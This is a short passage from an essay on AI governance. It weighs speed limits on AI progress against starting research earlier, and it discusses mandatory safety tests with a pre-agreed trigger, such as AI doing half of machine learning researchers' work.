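A speed limit of the kind Amodei proposes could lower the peak without bringing the start forward. If no tenfold improvement could take less than six months, the three in the example would take 24 months, and the peak would be the same as if people had found one of them in advance. But a speed limit has to apply to every serious competitor, while any company can speed up its research without permission, so an earlier start avoids the circularity problem that most plans for a slowdown face.

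Research could speed up at first and then be limited once AI takes over the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour mandatory safety tests that would slow progress at its peak, and suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. If forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, there was probably little time left by late 2026 for an earlier start. If the limit turns out to be further away than expected, speeding up would also be a hard mistake to correct, because nobody can take back a discovery.
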